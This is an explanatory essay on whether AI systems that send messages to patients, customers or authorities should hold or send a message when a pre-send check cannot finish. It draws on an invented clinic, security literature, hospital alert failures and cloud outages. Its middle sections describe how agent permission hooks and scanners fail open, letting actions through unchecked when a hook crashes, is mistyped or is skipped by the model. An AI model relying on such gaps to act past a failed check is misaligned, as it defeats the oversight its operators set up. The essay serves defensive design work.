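# Fail-closed and fail-open defaults in AI systems that draft or send messages to outsiders

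## How AI systems send messages, and what fail-closed and fail-open mean

Some AI systems draft messages to people outside the organisation that runs them, such as replies to patients and customers, reports to authorities, or messages to the maintainers of software projects. Some of these systems also send what they draft. Before a message goes out, the system normally checks the recipient, the type of message and whether the text is complete. Fail-closed and fail-open are the two basic rules for what happens when one of those checks cannot finish. Under a fail-closed rule, the system does not send the message, so outsiders may not get a message they needed. Under a fail-open rule, the system sends the message as if the check had passed, so outsiders may get one that should not have gone out.

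### The path of one message

A hypothetical clinic has an AI assistant that handles 1,000 incoming messages a week. It can answer patients, write to pharmacies and alert the doctor on call. Each part of this setup exists somewhere. On a Monday morning, a patient writes through the clinic's patient portal that her blood-pressure tablets have run out.

At intake, the mail service notifies the assistant's program that a message has arrived. Nylas, a company that gives programmers access to email accounts, warns in its documentation that the same notification can arrive twice and turn one message into two jobs. Its remedy is a key computed from the incoming message's identifier, so that a second attempt at the same reply returns the first result and the patient does not get two letters.

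The next step is triage, which means sorting the message by type and urgency to decide what happens to it. Clinics did this long before AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes a workflow where staff handle whatever falls within their scope of practice and forward messages to clinicians only if needed. Snider (2026) describes a health system that gives each department one clinical and one administrative pool of messages and chooses the pool based on the patient's last visit. It piloted AI for drafting and categorising, then rolled out automatic routing for administrative messages. In the invented clinic, the assistant labels the tablet message a routine renewal. A message about chest pain should get a different label and trigger an alert to the doctor.

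The assistant then fills in fields from the patient's record, such as the drug, the dose, her date of birth and the pharmacy's address. A language model drafts the text around them, in this case a request to the pharmacy and a short reply to the patient.

Both drafts now reach the send gate, the last check before sending. In Nylas's sample gate, ordinary program code runs three tests in a fixed order. It first checks a kill switch, a single flag that stops all sending. Then it checks that the recipient is on an allowlist, which contains the only addresses it may send to. Last, it counts recent messages against a cap, for which Nylas suggests 50 an hour and 200 a day per mailbox. If a draft passes all three tests, the program sends it and logs the recipient and the result. Nylas also advises logging refusals and keeping the language model out of the gate.

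### Drafts only, sends after approval, sends alone

What happens when a check fails depends on who sends the message. At the lowest level of authority, the AI writes and a person sends. The big medical-records companies describe their products as working this way. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use, describes an assistant named Art that drafts a note to the patient while the clinician looks through lab and imaging results. The clinician reviews and edits the draft before sharing it. At Memorial Hermann Health System, Art has helped care teams write over 55,000 messages. Epic's software also drafts replies to patients' own messages, which is the task closest to the invented clinic's. Becker's Hospital Review's *Not 'built in a vacuum'* reports that Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami adopted the English version in 2023 and has since added a Spanish one. SCRMC's *Epic Generative AI*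 (2025), an Epic product slide from April 2025 hosted by a hospital, states a blanket rule that clinicians review generated documentation before sending it.

Oracle's competing product works much the same way. *Create a New Message from an Open Inbox Item* explains that the user selects a button to generate a response, and the software sends nothing until the user selects Send. If the user closes the window first, the software saves the text as a draft.

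At the next level up, the software itself can send messages, but only after a person approves. Anthropic's assistant Claude reached this level on August 18, 2026, when the company announced that it could send email through Gmail. It could not do so before then, according to SMARTmania's *Claude se umí popasovat s příchozími e-maily*. By default, Claude asks for approval before each send, reply or forward, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. For a designer, this is very different from Oracle's button, though the person clicking may notice little change, because the software can now send messages and a setting restricts when it does. On Anthropic's business plans, the account's owner decides whether members may turn off the approval request.

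Claude also has an Auto mode, which puts it at the highest level, where the system sends messages on its own. In this mode, Claude can send an email without asking the user unless an automated check flags it as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Its support page does not cover what happens if the check fails to run, which is what a fail-closed or fail-open default determines.

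Meta's agent Muse belongs at this level too. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, and it can send emails on its own, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. A longer version in Republic World, *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps*, adds that a second agent monitors Muse's planned actions and in certain cases prompts it to seek authorisation first.

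Nylas, which sells the parts for building such a system, recommends autonomous sending for routine mail such as order confirmations and scheduling acknowledgements, but not for anything that commits a company to money, contracts or legal positions. It says developers should have an agent write only drafts for at least 14 days before letting it send alone, and that an agent that writes even one wrong draft in that time is not ready.

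For the clinic, 14 days is 2,000 messages. When no errors appear in a trial, a common rule of thumb estimates the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of messages. If 2,000 drafts contain no errors, the limit is 0.15%, or one to two wrong messages a week. Nylas also asks for a rehearsal of at least 100 messages with the gate active and the final send disabled. If those 100 contain no errors, the limit is 3%, or 30 wrong messages a week. Both limits assume that someone read the drafts closely enough to notice an error, and that future messages resemble the trial ones.

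### When a check cannot finish

The terms fail-closed and fail-open apply when a check returns no answer because a file will not load, a service does not respond or the information it needs is missing. They do not apply when a check returns "no", because that check has worked.

Nylas's kill switch makes a good illustration. The company suggests keeping the flag outside the program, for instance as a file that an operator can create in an emergency. Suppose the clinic's programmer writes the test in the obvious way: if the stop file exists, send nothing. One night the disk that holds the file goes offline. The program looks for a stop file, finds none and keeps sending. The clinic has a fail-open kill switch, though nobody there ever chose one. Had the programmer reversed the convention, so that the file meant "sending allowed", the same fault would have stopped all outgoing mail. (For settings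 there is also a middle course, fail stale, in which the system keeps using the last settings known to work.)

Both terms describe whether a message is sent, not whether the outcome is good. A fail-closed gate protects a patient's privacy when it holds back a lab result with a doubtful address, but it can also stop an alert about chest pain from reaching the doctor.

The term "fail-closed" also doesn't specify what happens to the unsent message. The system may hold it in a queue that a named person must clear, or drop it without telling anyone. Programmers can build a silent drop by accident. In Nylas's sample code, when the gate blocks a reply, the function writes one line to the log and ends, without queuing the reply or notifying staff. The clinic's 1,000 messages average 200 per working day, which is also Nylas's suggested daily cap. If each message gets one reply, the system would drop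 replies to a few patients on every busier-than-average day, leaving only log entries.

US security guidance goes further than that. The control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* includes alerting operators and giving them specific instructions on what to do next, though the instructions may be to do nothing.

### Permission rather than exclusion

The reversed kill switch follows a long-standing principle of computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for controlling who may use stored information. The second, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. The alternative is to allow access by default and try to list the reasons for refusing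 it. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that denying access to those objects is safer. They added that a mistaken refusal is noticed quickly.

They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. In a footnote that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course, they explained that many early ideas had spread by word of mouth or internal memorandum. When an idea came from another field, they tried to name whoever first noticed that it applied to protection in computers. Glaser may therefore have borrowed the principle from another field rather than invented it.

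Nylas's gate uses both designs. Its allowlist contains the addresses and company domains that may receive mail, and its denylist contains exceptions such as executives and press contacts. If the allowlist loads empty, nobody receives mail, and the staff will soon notice. If the denylist loads empty, an executive at a permitted domain starts receiving automated mail while everything else looks normal.

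Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about programs that read and change data, and they presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should check that any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

### What "safe" protects

Their label has since caused confusion, because people who fit doors use "fail safe" for the opposite behaviour. iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) explains that when the power goes off, a fail-safe electric lock is unlocked and a fail-secure lock is locked. An exit door with an electromagnetic lock has to release in a power cut so that people can get out. *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, likewise forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. But an outside door that unlocks in every power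 cut lets anyone in, which iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012) treats as a danger to the people inside as well as to property.

A fire-rated door must stay latched to hold back the fire, so NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) requires fail-secure electric strikes on fire-rated doors (the strike is the part of the frame that catches the latch). Stairwell doors must stay latched against the fire and also let people back out of a stairwell that has become dangerous, so builders use a lock that frees the handle but leaves the latch in place.

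Computer security uses "fail-safe" in two senses. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it both as a synonym for "fail-secure" and as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, even if the failure lets an intruder in. Shirey calls the two "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of internet standards not to use the term without defining it.

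The US standards agency, NIST, adopted only the second definition in its glossary entry *fail safe*. Its companion entry, *fail secure*, covers the opposite case, in which the system stays secure but the failure may still do damage. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "fail safe" in the first sense. It lists failing open as a flaw in *CWE-636* and traces it to designers who want a product to "fail functional" instead of "failing safe". One of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, is a network switch that normally passes traffic only to the intended machine. When the switch's address table overflows, it may broadcast the traffic, and an eavesdropper can then read it.

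A clinic assistant that cannot complete a check sends nothing if it is fail-safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but it might have to wake the doctor to be fail-safe in NIST's sense.

### Three ways for a check to fail

A check can fail to finish because the configuration is broken, triage is uncertain or a field is missing. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two, as small changes to the Monday morning message show.

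| Trigger | What happens in the clinic | What still works | If the gate fails closed | If the gate fails open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken configuration | A typing error makes the settings file unreadable, including the list of message types that need approval | Triage is confident and the patient's record is complete | Every outgoing message stops, alerts to the doctor included | Every message goes out, including those that needed approval |
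| Uncertain triage | The patient asks for tablets and adds that she felt faint this morning | Settings load and every field has a value | Neither the routine reply nor an alert leaves until a person reads her message | The assistant acts on its likeliest label, a routine renewal |
| Missing field | The record gives the drug but no dose | Settings load and triage is confident | The request to the pharmacy waits | The request leaves with a blank, or with a dose that the model made up |

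The triggers also differ in how many messages they affect. A broken settings file can affect all 1,000 messages in a week, while an empty dose field affects one prescription. The number for uncertain triage falls somewhere between and depends on how much doubt the clinic will accept before it calls a case uncertain.

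## The argument for holding a message when a check fails

The usual advice for all three failures is to hold the message. Written out, the argument for that advice has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a message after it has gone out.
2. A held message can still go out later.
3. If the hold was a mistake, somebody will notice and correct it.
4. A wrongly sent message costs more than a wrongly held one.

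Therefore, when a check cannot finish, the system should hold the message. If all four premises are true, there seems to be little reason to do anything else. But a clinic sends many kinds of messages, and the premises that are true of lab results may not all be true of reminders.

### Recalling a sent message

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how reversible they are. An action is exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A message to a patient fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The paper puts deliberate delivery to outsiders in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

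*Revisable by Design* (2026) is more lenient. It lists a sent email among "compensable" actions, which can't be exactly reversed but can be made acceptable by a later action, in this case a correction. Each view fits a different kind of error. If the clinic tells a patient that her appointment is at three when it is at two, a second message an hour later repairs nearly all the damage. A correction repairs none of the damage if the clinic sends her test result to her former husband.

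The "undo send" button in a mail program usually delays a message for a few seconds rather than recalling it, and the message goes out unless somebody cancels. A clinician who has just pressed Send may spot the wrong name at the top in time, but nobody is there to cancel when an assistant sends on its own at two in the morning. A longer delay, say until the clinic opens, gives staff a real chance to catch an error, but it makes every patient wait.

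*GoEX* (2024) proposed software that would let users review an agent's action afterward and undo it. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. For now, a designer should assume that a message sent to the wrong person can't be undone, and that wrong content can be corrected if somebody finds the error soon enough.

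### Sending a held message later

Urgent messages are the clearest exception, because an alert about chest pain is nearly worthless if the clinic doesn't send it until the next morning. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer for robots that has the same problem. The layer halts all actions if it crashes, and the paper acknowledges that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations".

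Even messages that aren't urgent go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance case in which a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions in an application and approves the policy. An inspection firm then reports a fourth exception. An agent that checks only whether an approval exists will issue the policy anyway. The proposed remedy is to tie the approval to the facts at the time the underwriter gave it, and to decide again if any of them change.

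The clinic's tablet request can go wrong in the same way. On Monday the gate holds the request because the dose is missing, and a nurse fills it in. On Tuesday the doctor lowers the dose. On Wednesday somebody clears the queue and releases Monday's draft, which still has the old dose. To prevent this, the system has to reread the fields from the record and run every check again before it releases a held message, and staff need a way to discard outdated drafts.

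### Noticing a wrong hold

The claim that somebody will notice a wrongly held message comes from computer security. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, described the protection rules of a shared computer at MIT. He wrote that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access wrongly, which is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let people in and may go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder repeated the point a year later in nearly the same words.

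Neither text explains who does the detecting, but on a shared computer it is probably the user who was refused access. He knows the file he asked for exists and has good reason to complain, while someone who gets into a file by mistake has no such reason.

When a check stops an outgoing message, the person harmed is usually not the one who asked to send it. If the clinic's gate wrongly holds a letter the assistant asked to send, the patient may not complain, because she may not know that anyone was writing to her. A wrongly sent message reaches somebody who can report it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Amazon's Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, who told them about it. The case is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues drew from public incident databases. Such databases contain only failures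 that somebody noticed, so they are a poor place to look for messages that never went out.

The best evidence comes from a hospital alerting system that did not use AI. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults in the on-screen reminders for doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In two cases reminders failed to appear, and in the other two they appeared when they shouldn't have.

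One of the missing reminders concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule that prompted doctors to order thyroid tests still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell slowly. Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear in a demonstration. The team estimated that about 9,800 of 33,000 reminders had gone missing. They then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days, apparently because someone had accidentally added two conditions to the rule. An estimated 177,000 of these reminders were missed. The equivalent reminders for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

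By contrast, users immediately reported the many unwanted reminders that appeared after a software upgrade, which included suggestions of mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy. In the remaining case, a drug-classification service restarted with a fault and began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet (the group that includes aspirin). The system then urged doctors to prescribe an antiplatelet to heart patients who were already taking one. Users began complaining almost at once, but finding the cause took several weeks.

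These results are the opposite of what Saltzer predicted. The aspirin reminder worked by exclusion, appearing for every heart patient except those on certain drugs, and the list of drugs came back empty. Saltzer expected this kind of failure to go unnoticed, but doctors reported it straight away. The amiodarone reminder worked by permission, appearing only for patients with a listed code, and its failure lasted more than three years.

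The study covers one hospital with home-built software, and it counts reminders rather than patients, so one child could account for many of the 177,000. The recipients were doctors who used the system every day. If they didn't notice that a familiar reminder had stopped, a patient is unlikely to notice the absence of a letter she has never seen. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital officers in charge of clinical software, a sample they call unrepresentative. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. Most of these hospitals were therefore relying on complaints, which reveal unwanted alerts much more reliably than missing ones.

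Whether anyone notices a held message seems to depend on whether the recipient expects it and knows when it is late. A patient who asked for tablets on Monday will ring by Wednesday if she has heard nothing, much like Saltzer's user at his terminal. A patient whose record should have triggered a letter about a new drug risk will not ring, because she does not know a letter was due. The premise that someone will notice is therefore fairly safe for replies but unsafe for anything the organisation sends on its own initiative. Even with replies, the patient may complain by writing to the same assistant, whose gate may then hold the answer to her complaint.

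### Four messages

Whether a wrong send does more harm than a wrong hold depends on the message. The number of each error also matters, since a gate that holds 100 messages to stop two bad ones makes 98 small errors to avoid two larger ones. Four invented cases show how much the answer can vary.

For an appointment reminder, the stakes are low whether the system holds the message or sends it. The patient already has the appointment, so a missing reminder leads at worst to a missed visit, and a reminder with the wrong date does about the same harm. The patient won't notice that no reminder came, but the clinic will notice if the patient misses the visit. Holding the reminder is reasonable until a day or so before the appointment.

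An abnormal test result is a harder case. Sending it to the wrong person is a breach of privacy that no correction can repair, which favours holding the message. The patient knows she had a blood test, so in principle she could ask for the result. But many clinics tell patients they will be in touch only if something is wrong, and a patient who has heard that will take silence to mean her result is normal. Holding the message then misinforms her just as a wrong letter would, and it delays her treatment.

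Suppose next that a county's system drafts evacuation warnings and cannot confirm the boundary of a wildfire zone. A warning held until tomorrow is useless. Residents don't know that a warning is being held, so they will discover the mistake only when they see the fire. A false warning would make them spend a night away from home and trust the next warning less, but the county can end the disruption by issuing an all-clear. The argument for holding therefore fails in this case, unless a person can confirm the boundary within minutes.

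The last case is a company whose assistant reads customers' messages and drafts a report to the police that one of them is planning violence. A mistaken report may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, and an apology afterwards won't undo that. Judged by the harm a mistaken message could do, this is the strongest of the four cases for holding. But if the threat is real, neither the police nor the intended victim knows that a draft is sitting in a queue, so nobody outside the company will complain about the delay. Outsiders may therefore be least able to notice a held message in the cases where the argument for holding is strongest, and the company has to notice it itself.

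### What "closed" can mean

The argument for withholding a message depends heavily on what the gate does next. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating business agents, recommends that a system in doubt fail closed, escalate, quarantine the item, narrow the action or mark its output as having no effect. Five forms of withholding matter most for outgoing messages.

| Form | Can the message still go out? | Who learns of the hold? | What reaches an outsider? |
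|---|---|---|---|
| Silent drop | No | Nobody, unless someone reads the log | Nothing |
| Hold with an owner and a deadline | Yes, after fresh checks | The owner | Nothing until release |
| Neutral acknowledgement to the sender | Only if the system also keeps the draft | The person who wrote in, if the wording is candid | A short message that may itself be wrong |
| Question to the staff member using the assistant | Yes, once that person answers | That person, if present | Nothing until the answer |
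| Escalation to a person on duty | Yes, or that person can telephone instead | The person on duty, at once | Whatever that person decides |

Silently dropping a message when a check fails prevents a wrong send, but the message cannot go out later and nobody will notice that it is missing. If the system instead holds the message and assigns it to an employee, it can still be sent, and the employee, rather than the patient, is responsible for noticing that it hasn't gone out.

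A question works best when a single fact is missing, such as the dose. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions for the programs that turn a model's replies into actions. It requires such a program to show its own reason for asking before it shows any text from the model, because the model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous action. In the clinic, the nurse should see "no dose in the record" before the assistant's fluent draft.

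Escalation interrupts somebody, so it helps to let the software try to fix the problem first. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests and safeguards for AI agents, a guard rule can return a faulty action to the agent with feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the rule permanently blocks the action and sends a person an alert with the full history and all the feedback.

Developers who rely on automated scores may see no benefit in holding a message when a check fails. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which concerns agents that build software in stages, distinguishes a silent failure, in which a defect ships undetected, from a stall, in which work stops until a person decides. Enforced checks turn silent failures into visible stalls, but an automated test with no person in it scores both as failures. The same scoring would make a careful hold queue look worthless. Holding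 a message also helps only if somebody can see that it is being held, so silently dropping the message removes the benefit.

### Acknowledgements

A brief acknowledgement tells the patient that her message arrived, but it is also an outgoing message and can go wrong in the same ways as the reply. If the gate held the reply because the address looked doubtful, the acknowledgement would go to the same doubtful address.

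Even a notice that seems to contain no information can disclose something. Early versions of MIT's shared computer warned users who tried to give file access to a person who did not exist. The designers dropped the check, Saltzer explains, because the warning's presence or absence revealed whether someone was a registered user. Similarly, a message that says only "Thank you for contacting the fertility clinic" tells a relative who reads it that the recipient contacted the clinic.

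An acknowledgement can also stop the patient from following up, which is the one signal that would have exposed a wrong hold. "A clinician will reply shortly" gives the patient a reason to wait, and it is false if nobody is looking at the queue. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) documents this effect in a records system without AI at a US veterans' hospital. The system showed clinicians that their orders had gone through while it diverted more than 11,000 of them to a queue the staff didn't know about, so the clinicians had no reason to chase them. The older system had rejected invalid orders and alerted the clinicians.

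A safer acknowledgement uses fixed wording, goes back through the channel the patient used, and promises nothing that depends on the queue, so the patient still has a reason to act. It could say, "Your message has arrived, but nobody has read it yet. If you feel worse, call this number."

### Visible, owned and timed

With these repairs, the argument justifies holding a message only if staff can see the hold, a named person is responsible for clearing it, and the deadline for clearing it falls before the message stops being useful.

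Naming an owner for held messages isn't enough. At Newcastle Hospitals in England, some letters needed a second clinician's signature. If that clinician had not switched their user status to "signing clinician", the letter stayed unsent in a folder, according to Computing's *24,000 letters to patients lost by NHS hospital*. A single owner can also become a bottleneck. Saltzer warned that when too many decisions depend on one administrator, users develop habits that bypass the administrator. In a clinic, that would mean staff pasting held drafts into ordinary email. If the gate holds 5% of the clinic's 1,000 weekly messages and each takes three minutes to review, the owner needs half an hour per working day. At 30%, the owner needs three hours per working day, and the clinic has to pay for that time.

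The deadline for getting a held message to a reviewer should be counted back from the time the message stops being useful. Suppose a patient has an appointment at nine on Thursday and needs a day's notice to rearrange her work. The reminder has to leave by nine on Wednesday. If a reviewer needs two working hours and the clinic is open from eight to five, the held message has to reach the reviewer by four on Tuesday. Under a fixed routine, such as clearing the queue at nine every weekday morning, a message held at ten on Friday waits 71 hours, until nine on Monday, whatever its deadline.

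A system that holds messages also needs a rule for when the deadline arrives and nobody has looked. Joshi lists three options for agents that need a person's approval: refuse after a timeout, wait without limit, or wait without limit but send one reminder. Four of the five programs that Joshi tested on this point wait without limit. Joshi's rule is that software should never answer an approval request on the person's behalf. That is sensible when a programmer's agent pauses over lunch, since the stalled work is the programmer's own. But when the message is meant for a patient, holding it without limit has the same effect as not sending it.

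A timer that sends the held message when it expires makes the gate fail-open with a delay, and one that deletes the message only delays the drop. At the deadline, the system should therefore first pass the hold to a deputy, then to whoever is on duty, with a louder alarm each time. If nobody responds, the system needs a final default, which managers have to choose in advance for each type of message. For the appointment reminder, if the address is sound, the system could send a reduced version that asks the patient to confirm the time with the clinic. It should keep the test result in the queue and continue raising alarms until a clinician telephones the patient. It should send the evacuation warning. It should hold the police report and keep calling managers, who can ring the police themselves.

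When the system can detect that nobody is on duty, a deadline only wastes time. Joshi argues that an agent running unattended should refuse at once and report that nobody is there, but presents this rule as a belief that hasn't been tested. At two on a Saturday morning, the clinic's system would pass a possible chest-pain case straight to the on-call doctor instead of starting a two-hour clock for a nurse who returns on Monday. The alert to the doctor has to bypass the send gate, because otherwise an unreadable settings file would block it along with the message.

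## Broken configurations

A send gate depends on settings such as the allowlist, the list of message types that need approval, and the address of any service that scans drafts. The settings file can be missing, the check that uses it can crash or time out, or a setting can be wrong or out of date. An error handler runs only when the program detects a problem, and the program usually can't detect that a setting is wrong or out of date.

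### Four faults in one gate

This gate for the invented clinic reads the settings, runs three tests and sends the message if it passes them all.

```
gate(message):
    try:
        settings = read(settings_file)
        if message.recipient not in settings.allowlist:   return HOLD
        if message.type in settings.needs_approval:       return HOLD
        if scan(message, time_limit = 10 seconds) = BAD:  return HOLD
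        return SEND
    on error:
        return ON_ERROR
```

ON_ERROR is SEND in the fail-open version and HOLD in the fail-closed version.

| Fault | Example | Fail-open gate | Fail-closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent file | A software update deletes the settings | Sends every message, to any address | Holds every message |
| Crash or timeout | The scanning service doesn't answer | Sends the draft unscanned | Holds the draft |
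| Wrong value | A test system has a copy of the live allowlist | Sends practice letters to real patients | Sends practice letters to real patients |
| Out-of-date settings | A patient has had her former husband removed, but the gate reads yesterday's list | Writes to him | Writes to him |

A wrong value or an old list causes no error, so ON_ERROR never comes into play and both gates send. (The same goes for a rule that has dropped out of a language model's context.)

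Even a missing configuration file may cause no error, because programmers often write the reading step to treat a missing file as an empty one. The list of message types that need approval would then be empty, and a gate that relied only on that list would send every message, whatever its error handler was set to do.

Without a time limit on the scan, a fail-closed gate would wait forever if the scanning service never responded. It would neither send the message nor queue it, so it would silently drop the message.

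### What agent software does when a check fails

gptme is an AI agent that can run shell commands and change files. When a programmer uses it inside a code editor, it first asks the editor for permission. Bob (2026), in *Fail-Closed*, found three places where gptme approved the action if that request failed for any reason. After a timeout, a dropped connection or a garbled reply, it logged a warning and went ahead. The fix, in March 2026, changed the answer on error from yes to no.

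Bob considers three excuses for approving an action when the permission check hits an error: the user wants the agent to keep working, refusals are annoying, and the user is watching anyway. Bob answers the last convincingly by pointing out that people set up permission checks because they don't watch every action. Bob answers the complaint about annoyance by saying that a check that often fails needs repair. That works when the annoyed person is at the keyboard, but a patient who isn't expecting a letter won't complain when it doesn't arrive.

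Even after the fix, gptme runs every action without asking if nobody has configured a permission server, so that it keeps working for people who never used the checks. A messaging system built this way couldn't tell whether a clinic wanted no rules or had lost the ones it had. Nylas's email service has a similar gap, because an agent's account with no sending policy can send as much email as the customer's billing plan allows. It would be safer if somebody had to set "no limit" explicitly.

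Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users add their own checks, called hooks, which run at set points such as just before an action. A hook can guard any tool that a connected server provides, so it could guard one that sends email. Each hook returns a number, called an exit code, when it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, code 2 blocks the action, but most other failures let it proceed, including when the hook's script crashes, times out, prints garbled output or doesn't exist. Even code 1, the conventional code for failure, doesn't block the action by itself. If a user mistypes the path to a script, the check never runs, and the main sign is an error notice in the session's transcript.

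On October 8, 2026, Anthropic added a setting called `onFailure`. If the user sets it to "block", all of the failures above stop the action; if the user leaves it out, the action normally still goes ahead. On Windows computers without Git Bash, however, some failed hooks block the action even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Anthropic warns that such a hook stops blocking once somebody installs Git for Windows, so an unrelated installation can turn a fail-closed check into a fail-open one. Even with `onFailure` set to "block", the action proceeds if a hook calls a tool on a connected server and the tool reports an error.

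On October 14, Anthropic changed the default for plugin hooks in Claude Code, which now refuses an action if a plugin hook that could block the action can't receive it or return an answer. Claude Code now has both fail-closed and fail-open defaults, so users have to know which kind of hook is checking an action.

Cursor, a competing code editor, uses the same exit codes and describes its hooks as fail-open by default. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on its support forum, a user reported that a command ran despite a hook meant to block it, because the hook's output was malformed. The person who replied agreed that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks.

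Some developers choose to have a tool fail open when its configuration is broken. *Design Decisions*, the notes for a tool that scans prompts and responses for security problems, lists a missing or invalid settings file among the errors that let everything through. It explains that an infrastructure problem shouldn't stop a developer's work, and that scanning is "a guardrail, not a gate". This position is coherent if another control blocks unsafe prompts and responses.

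A related plugin, for agents built on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, also scans the messages an agent writes and lets its operator choose either default. *fail modes*, a page of its documentation, rules out combining fail-closed with letting the language model decide when to scan. If the model skips the scan, no scan has failed, so the error handler never runs. The clinic's gate has to call the scanner itself for the same reason.

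### The case for failing open

A wrongly refused action on a programmer's own computer wastes a few minutes. The strongest argument for failing open comes from much larger systems, where one broken check can stop everything that depends on it. The examples below come from cloud services and don't involve AI-written messages.

API requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Service Control failed on June 12, 2025. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added code for extra quota checks two weeks earlier that lacked proper error handling. A policy change containing blank fields then spread worldwide within seconds. The new code crashed when it read the blank fields, and Service Control crashed again each time it restarted because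 the fields were still there.

ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the outage lasted more than two and a half hours and affected services including Spotify and Fitbit. If Google had skipped the new check instead, some customers might have exceeded their quotas for a few hours. Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open" and keeps serving requests when a check fails.

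That promise seems right for quotas, but Service Control also checks authorisation, and it is unclear from the report whether the new design would let requests through when that check fails. Letting a customer use too much computing time does little harm compared with letting a stranger read the customer's files.

Nobody at Google seems to have chosen how Service Control failed. ThousandEyes inferred from the errors that the same blank fields had different effects in different places. Some copies of the service crashed, and others seem to have treated a blank as "no permissions" and refused the request. Spotify's requests got steady refusals throughout. When programmers don't write an error handler, the way a service fails depends on accidents like these.

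Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two outages soon afterwards. On November 18, 2025, it distributed new data for a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots. The software couldn't read the data, and websites became unreachable as a result. Cloudflare says its code had assumed inputs would always be valid. The second outage, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic the company serves, according to Cloudflare (2025). The company then announced that if a configuration file was corrupt, its systems would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it.

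At both companies, the broken check protected against a modest harm, but its failure stopped a service that millions of people were using. Some checks in a message gate involve the same imbalance. If the clinic's program can't read its own hourly count of messages, but the email provider still enforces a daily cap, there is little reason to hold 200 letters.

### Using the last good settings

Cloudflare said in 2026 that its systems use the last configuration known to work where they can, which it calls "fail stale". When that isn't possible, its engineers have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, by asking whether reduced service is better than none. If Cloudflare distributed an unreadable bot file today, its software would reject the file and keep the old one. If the old one were missing, the software would let the traffic through.

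Claude Code does something similar with rules that an organisation's owners set centrally. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains that the program fetches these rules at startup and every hour. If the startup fetch fails, the program uses its saved copy. If the computer has never fetched the rules, the program starts without them, although any rules installed on the computer itself still apply. Organisations can turn on a setting that makes the program exit instead.

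Claude Code applies most saved settings at once, but it ignores saved values such as proxy addresses and login credentials until Anthropic's server confirms the rules, because an old or altered value could redirect the request that fetches the new rules. The choice between using a stale value, failing open and failing closed can therefore differ from one setting to the next.

### Whether that order suits messages

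When the clinic has no usable settings at all, it should hold most messages, with exceptions for urgent alerts and for checks that guard against something minor. A network has to serve a web page or fail because the visitor is waiting for it, but most letters can wait a few hours, so a message gate can also hold them. A letter to the wrong person also does more damage than a bot that loads a page.

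Falling back on saved settings carries over better to messaging systems, but how well it works depends on what the settings contain. A slightly old bot classifier is only slightly worse at spotting bots, but an old allowlist still includes the person the clinic removed this morning, even if nearly all its other entries are correct.

Suppose the clinic removes *r* outside contacts from its allowlist per day, each of whom would normally get *m* messages per day, and the gate's copy of the list stays frozen for *T* days. A contact removed *s* days into the freeze keeps getting messages for the remaining *T* − *s* days. Over the whole freeze, the expected number of wrongly sent messages is *rmT*²/2.

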